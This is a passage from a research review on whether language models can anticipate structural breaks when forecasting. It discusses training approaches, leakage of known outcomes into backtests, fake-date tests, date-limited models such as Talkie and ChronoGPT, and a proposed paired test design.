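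Evidence on long horizons is weaker still. *OpenForecaster*, a post about the model from Chandak and colleagues, reports tests on predictions for 2025 to 2028. Most of those events hadn't happened yet, so the tests measured logical consistency rather than accuracy. Training reduced violations by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, but it made the model worse at following one basic rule, that the chances of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. Consistency is also weak evidence that a model expects change, since a forecaster who gives every change a 0% chance can be perfectly consistent.

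None of the studies here reward forecasts of quantities, so they don't address the extreme overestimates that became more common in Llama's long-range epidemic forecasts after post-training. Chandak's study rewards answers that are names and places, and the others reward probabilities for fixed outcomes.

### Updating a model continually

If what a model learned goes out of date, developers could keep training it. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this every day. It collects up to 500 questions that should resolve the next day, has a model search for evidence and forecast, then updates the model's parameters using the outcomes. Over eight days, three small models generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration.

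Eight days is too short to show whether a model can keep up with a changing world. A typical question was whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. The system also discarded about 36% of questions because it couldn't find an answer on time, and some of these were about events that had been postponed or cancelled. A model that rarely learns from postponed events might come to expect events to happen on schedule.

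Updating a model on new text, without any forecasting, also has limits. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Luu and colleagues that measured how models' performance declines as text gets newer. Across eight tasks, further training on recent text recovered only part of the loss.

Continual updating can help a model learn sooner that a break has happened. If a war doubles the rate of some kind of event, a model updated daily could start to adjust within days, while an ordinary model would need retrieval or a new version. But the updated model learns the new rate from events that follow the break, so updating doesn't by itself help it predict the break.

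### Training on dated text

Another approach is to control the dates of a model's training text. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes several families of models trained this way. TiMaGPT is a set of twelve small models, each trained only on text from before a particular year between 2011 and 2022. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on text up to 1913.

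These models could help with the shortage of breaks. A current model's training text already covers the First World War, the Depression and the 2008 financial crisis, so it can't be trained to forecast them. A model whose text ends in 1913 could be trained to forecast all three, using the same steps as *Future-as-Label*. So far, researchers have built these models mainly to study the past or to test forecasts without leakage, and no study cited here has trained one on later outcomes.

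It would also be difficult, because old text is scarce, which limits how capable the models can be. *A Language Model from 1913* used 54 billion tokens, a tiny amount by current standards. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), a paper on the ChronoGPT family, warns that digitized documents sometimes carry incorrect dates, which can let later information into the training data. And learning how empires collapsed might not teach a model much about how software markets collapse.

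A less ambitious version keeps modern text but labels it with dates. *Wieszcz-XIX* cites 2022 work by Dhingra and colleagues that made the date explicit, so users could ask the model for a fact as of a particular year. This addresses confusion about when a fact was true, but doesn't address how to forecast when it will stop being true.

Fine-tuning a model to treat a later year as the present looks less promising. When van Adrichem and colleagues tried it, the year in the models' answers changed easily, but their verb tenses mostly didn't change to match. Even if this worked completely, it would correct only the year the model treats as the present, not how much change it predicts.

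### Invented events and simulated worlds

Lee, Yang and colleagues propose giving models false histories. A developer would choose a real event, such as the successful third flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket in March 2024, and a date when the outcome was still uncertain. The model would read real news up to that date, followed by invented articles leading to the opposite outcome, such as reports of trouble in engine tests before a failed launch. The model would have to use the articles, because its memory of the real launch would give the wrong answer.

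Lee, Yang and colleagues report no forecasting results for the proposal. They cite a 2023 study of ordinary question answering, by Neeman and colleagues, in which training on altered documents made models rely more on the text they were given. That helps after a change has made old knowledge wrong, but it isn't the same as anticipating the change.

The method may also reproduce the model's errors about probability. It uses the model's own estimates to decide which invented outcomes to include, so that it doesn't distort how often things happen. If a model assigns a 2% chance to a change when the true figure is 5%, the invented histories may include that change too rarely.

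Lee, Yang and colleagues also suggest training on real events that the model has read about but doesn't remember well. They describe at least one result, from Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to predict which of two research ideas would perform better. After training on 7,000 older pairs, the model chose correctly in 77% of 1,500 pairs from after its cutoff, while untrained models did no better than chance. If this works for other subjects, developers could train on events from a much longer period, including recessions and crises. Lee, Yang and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether the skill would carry over to general forecasting.

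Simulated worlds could supply as many breaks as a developer wants. The strategy games and artificial epidemics described earlier have served as tests, but they could also be used for training. The model would make a forecast, the simulation would continue, sometimes with changed rules, and the CRPS would determine the reward. This scoring would penalize forecasts of impossible numbers of cases, which yes-or-no questions seldom do. This too is a proposal, and the nearest evidence is that Gao and colleagues reduced a model's tendency to extrapolate from recent share returns by training it on actual returns.

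The hardest choice would be how often to change the rules. Suppose they change in 30% of the simulated worlds, and the model learns to assign a 30% chance of change to every case. If the rules change in only 5% of the cases it later faces, its average Brier score on whether they will change is 0.11, worse than the 0.05 it would get by always ruling out a change. Developers would have to vary the rate across simulated worlds and give the model evidence from which to estimate it, so that it learns to judge how stable a particular situation is rather than memorizing a single rate.

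## How to test whether a model can anticipate a break

A developer who has trained a model to expect change needs to test whether the training worked. Structural breaks are rare, so waiting for new ones could take years. Researchers usually backtest instead, which means they ask a forecaster about events whose outcomes are already known. But a model may remember those outcomes, such as the fall in American house prices after 2005.

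### How the answer leaks

Leakage happens when a forecaster has information about the outcome that it isn't supposed to have. The most obvious source is training data, which can leak even events after a model's stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden had met China's president Xi Jinping that year. The model reported no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It could have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. Still, a tester would be wise to skip events from the first few months after a stated cutoff.

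Search results can also leak information about later events, even when the tester restricts them by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got prominent results about American politics, although few people connected that date with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. One page had the wrong date. Another discussed the Electoral College, and probably ranked highly because the search engine had learned from later events. This is especially damaging in a test of breaks, because the choice of articles can hint at the coming break even when every article predates it. A search method that only counts matching words avoids this ranking problem but finds worse articles.

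The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose a tester in 2025 asks a model to predict, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. If the model can detect that the question has already been resolved, it can infer that the answer is No, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another. They recommend using only questions for which the tester could have confirmed every possible answer by the test date.

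A test can also omit breaks without anyone noticing. If a company closes early in 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so a program that later generates questions from the news is unlikely to produce one about the company's revenue that autumn. That question, whose answer would be zero, would have tested whether a model can anticipate a break.

### Why telling a model to forget fails

The simplest way to test a model on past events is to tell it to ignore everything after some date, but it may still use what it remembers. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in particular quarters would exceed 2.5%, as it had in about half of them. The model was right for 97.6% of quarters before this invented cutoff and 98.0% of those after it. The second figure is much too high to be forecasting. After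 its real cutoff, in October 2023, the model was right 40% of the time, though that figure is imprecise because at most eight quarters had passed by the date of the paper.

The paper explains why no instruction can solve this. A tester wants the first of these answers and gets the second:

wanted answer = the y that maximises S(y; Q, θₜ)

observed answer = the y that maximises S(y; Q, θ)

S is the score the model gives to answer y to question Q. θ stands for the model's actual parameters, and θₜ for the parameters it would have had if it had been trained only on information from before date t. An instruction changes Q but not θ. A low score after the instruction wouldn't prove that the model had forgotten, because it might be imitating a worse forecaster.

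Removing names and dates from the material often fails as well. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a transcript of an earnings call by the furniture company Ethan Allen, with the company's name and all numbers, places and dates hidden. The model still identified the company, the quarter and the year. When given Apple's transcripts with the same details hidden, it recognised the company every time and got the quarter and year right in 93.2% of them.

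Merrill and colleagues used unlabelled series, which reveal much less than a transcript does. Recognising the series would also have improved the models' forecasts, but the more capable models did worse, so this kind of leakage probably can't explain the results.

### Fake dates

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, looked for leakage without checking what a model has memorised. They gave models the US interest rate, growth and inflation figures available on a real date, such as 15 November 2008, and asked for forecasts a year ahead, telling them to use no other knowledge from the preceding three years or later. Then they repeated the request with the same figures and knowledge limit, but said that it was February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should give the same forecasts both times.

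They did this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, sampling 100 forecasts for each version. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 failed on all three economic figures. The gaps were especially large around the 2007–09 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic, so a backtest is least trustworthy around the breaks that are most important to include.

With the figures from November 2008, all the models gave lower forecasts when they had the real date, mostly because they read the figures as the start of a recession. With the fake date, they treated inflation as the greater danger. DeepSeek's explanations didn't always mention real events from the crisis. It argued from the low interest rate, which sounds reasonable, but with the fake date it drew the opposite conclusion from the same rate. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to check for leakage.

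A failed test doesn't prove that a model looked ahead, because the date itself might affect the forecast. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by moving the information cutoff to August 2025 and varying only the future date. Most forecasts changed much less than in the main test, although a few of Qwen3's changed about as much. The models also failed a second version of the test, in which the information cutoff was the same as the forecast date. Some of that failure may come from what they know about the months before the forecast date. Using that knowledge is legitimate, but it can still make a backtest overstate the model's accuracy, because a model knows much less about the period after its release.

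### Better instructions

Instructions to forget later events usually fail when those events affect the answer indirectly. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports that they succeeded 82.5% of the time when the question asked directly about a fact that had changed, 70.0% when it asked about a word's meaning, and only 19.2% when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020. If it answers 2021, it has used its knowledge of the pandemic, which the question never mentions. Knowledge of a break would leak into forecasts of house prices or airline bookings in the same way.

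Models trained to reason did better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved the results by having the model write something before it answers. It first restates its cutoff, then recalls facts relevant to the question along with their years. These were the success rates on indirect questions, counting only answers that were correct for the earlier date:

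| Model | Instruction only | With both recall steps | With a request to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 59% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 66% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62% | 70% | 61% |

Asai and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning brings up facts from after the cutoff. But this reasoning doesn't always hurt. On a separate test that asked Llama whether a named historical event had ever occurred, success rose from 72% to 82% with step-by-step reasoning and to about 90% with the two recall steps.

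The two papers also report different success rates for the basic instruction. With the same instruction, and with any changed answer counted as a success, GPT-4o succeeded on 14% of indirect questions in the first paper and 57% in the second. In the second, Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without the instruction, which may explain much of the difference. In the first, a model that had always expected the Olympics in 2020 would have failed because its answer didn't change.

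Even a method that stops a model from recalling outcomes 70% of the time is too unreliable for a test of breaks. Suppose a model can't anticipate breaks and forecasts a 5% chance of each one, except in the 30% of cases where it recalls that the break happened and forecasts 95%. Its average forecast for breaks that happened will be 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 5%, or 32%, so it will appear to have anticipated many of them.

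### Three ways round the problem

A tester can avoid asking models to forget by using a model that never saw the outcome, an event that hasn't happened, or a world that doesn't exist:

| Test | Risk of leakage | Supply of breaks | Waiting time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained only on text before a date | Some, from wrongly dated text | All those since the cutoff | None | The models are much less capable |
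| Live questions | Almost none | A few a year | Months or years | One event can decide many questions |
| Simulated worlds | Almost none | As many as the tester wants | Little | Results may not carry over to the real world |

The yearly ChronoGPT models show both the promise and the difficulty of training only on text from before a given date. Their developers excluded later documents and also had GPT-4.1 screen the example fine-tuning conversations, rejecting any that might depend on knowledge from after 1999.

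To check for leakage, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* had each version of its model complete a list of American presidents. None of the 73 answers for elections after a version's cutoff was right, which is good evidence against leakage. The versions with cutoffs in 2005, 2006 and 2007 answered "George W." for 2008, 2016, 2020 and 2024. They were probably producing a name that was common in their training text rather than showing level persistence. The list for 2016 already included Barack Obama as the latest president, so a forecaster who expected no change would have repeated Obama.

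The ChronoGPT models have about as many parameters as a small Qwen model that was trained on 31 times as much text. An automatic judge preferred their answers to the Qwen model's only 13% to 17% of the time. If such a model fails to anticipate a break, we can't tell whether the break was unforeseeable or the model was too weak.

Models with older cutoffs allow tests on larger breaks. *Wieszcz-XIX* lists Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. A tester could ask the same question of models with cutoffs before and after the start of a war, to see how much the answer depends on having read about the war.

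### What Talkie expects

Talkie is a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes an early attempt to measure how well it anticipates the future. The researchers took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and measured how improbable each one was according to the model. Descriptions of events after 1930 were more improbable, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s, after which the improbability levelled off.

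This measure rises with both unexpected events and unfamiliar words. A sentence about a computer program might score as surprising for Talkie because of its vocabulary, even if the model could have predicted that such machines would exist. Comparing surprise before and after a cutoff can also mislead. Luo and colleagues found that text from after the cutoff was 41% harder for Talkie to predict than earlier text, but only 19% harder for a smaller model called TimeCapsuleLLM. The smaller model declined less because it was worse on both sets of text and so had less room to decline, not because it anticipated the future better.

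Talkie's written answers are easier to interpret. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reproduces some from the makers' website. Talkie's answer about 2026 describes a Europe of a billion people, criss-crossed by railways, with steamships taking ten days between London and New York. The population is about a third too high, so the answer overestimates population change and underestimates change in transport. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days, so the ten-day crossing was out of date even at Talkie's cutoff. One possible reason is that its training text goes back to 1831, according to *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past. Talkie was only modestly good at matching the style of a particular decade in that test.

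When asked whether there would be a second world war, Talkie predicted there would not, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Its answer also included warnings about animosities in Europe and possible conflict between China and Japan, so it didn't rule out a war. We can't tell from a single answer without a probability whether Talkie underestimated the chance of war.

Talkie's answers may also not have been real forecasts. Levine and colleagues report that it knows some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany because their filter missed some later text. They also used Claude models to train it for conversation, which may have affected its answers. They plan much larger versions and better filters. Poor scans are another obstacle. In their experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old documents learned 30% as efficiently as models trained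 on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

### Live questions and simulated worlds

Paleka and colleagues call live questions the gold standard. Besides the wait for answers, the main difficulty is that a single event can affect many of them. In September 2024, a forecaster could have assumed that one candidate was certain to win the American presidential election and answered every political question about 2025 on that basis. If that candidate won, the forecaster would probably have beaten a more careful rival. Similarly, a model that always expects war will do well in a year when one begins. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, with new forecasts for each, which means waiting even longer.

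Simulations avoid the wait and, unlike real history, can be rerun. A tester can stop a simulated world at the moment of the forecast and run it forward 1,000 times with different random events. If a government falls in 180 of those runs, the right forecast was 18%, whatever happens in any single run.

But a simulation's designer decides what kinds of breaks occur and how often, and a model that handles those well may do badly with real ones. Merrill and colleagues found the same failure in simulated epidemics and real measles data, but not in influenza data. Simulations also can't show whether a model mistakes its training date for the present, because that depends on the real text it was trained on.

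### A test that could separate the four views

The design proposed below combines parts of the tests above, but none of the studies cited here has run it. Its simulated half supplies plenty of breaks, and its live half uses real series and covers the effects of the model's own cutoff.

Each series that breaks has a partner with a similar history that doesn't break. In the simulated half, the tester runs the same world twice and changes the rules in one run. In the live half, the tester collects groups of similar series in advance, such as rents in comparable cities, and pairs them after some have broken. Without the partners, a model that predicts a crash for every series would score very well.

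If two histories are identical and nothing warns of the break, the right forecast is the same for both. In some pairs, the documents for one series should therefore include a warning, such as a report that a vaccine is close to approval. A model that can anticipate breaks should raise its probability of a break for that series but not for the other.

Half of the series in the simulated test will contain a break, but breaks should be much rarer in the worlds the test represents. If breaks happen in 5% of those worlds, each series with a break should have a weight of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 in the average score, and each series without one should have a weight of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. Otherwise the test would reward a model for expecting a break half the time.

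For the live half, the tester asks every question in four versions: with the date only, with recent news only, with both, and with neither. In the news-only version, the tester must remove dates from the articles. Some questions should ask about "a year from now" and others should name the target date. As a control, the tester also moves the stated date by one day, because Zahran and colleagues found that even this can change some answers.

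In both halves, the model forecasts at several horizons, from a month to a few years, and gives percentiles from the 1st to the 99th. The tester scores the full distribution with the CRPS to catch absurdly high forecasts. The tester also applies the logarithmic score to the probability of a break, to catch forecasts that treat a small chance as zero.

For example, suppose two quantities both stood at 100 at the model's cutoff and were growing by 2% a month. One keeps growing. The other stopped growing ten months later, at 122, and has stayed there. Fifteen months after the cutoff, the tester asks where each will be in a year. The first will reach about 171 if growth continues, and the second will still be at 122 if nothing else changes. The four views predict different results:

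| View | Effect of stating the date alone | Effect of adding the news | What happens with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models take their training date for the present | Raises both forecasts from about 127 to 171 | Lowers the second forecast to 122 | Little error remains |
| Models lack recent news | Small | Lowers the second forecast from about 171 to 122 and narrows both ranges | Future breaks get about the right probability |
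| Expecting little change is usually right | Small | Small across the whole set, since few series have broken | Future breaks get a low but accurate probability, which rises with the horizon |
| Models extend recent patterns too far | Small | Leaves the second forecast too high, perhaps at 155 | Future breaks get too little probability, and the highest percentiles are far too high |

You get 127 by counting 12 months of growth from the cutoff, and 155 by adding another year of the old growth to 122. If the first view is right, stating today's date will make little difference when the question names the target date.

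The second and third views are the hardest to separate because, under both, a well-informed model should give sound probabilities. They differ mainly in how much of the total error the news removes, and both could be partly right. A model with a status quo bias will give future breaks too little probability at every horizon. It may also forecast about 135, the current value, for the first quantity even when given the date and the news.

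The simulated half could be finished within days, but the live half would take at least a year and need about 300 independent series. If 5% of them break and the model's forecasts average 2.5%, there will be 15 breaks instead of the seven or eight implied by the forecasts. This gap is about two standard errors, just enough to suggest that the model underestimates breaks.
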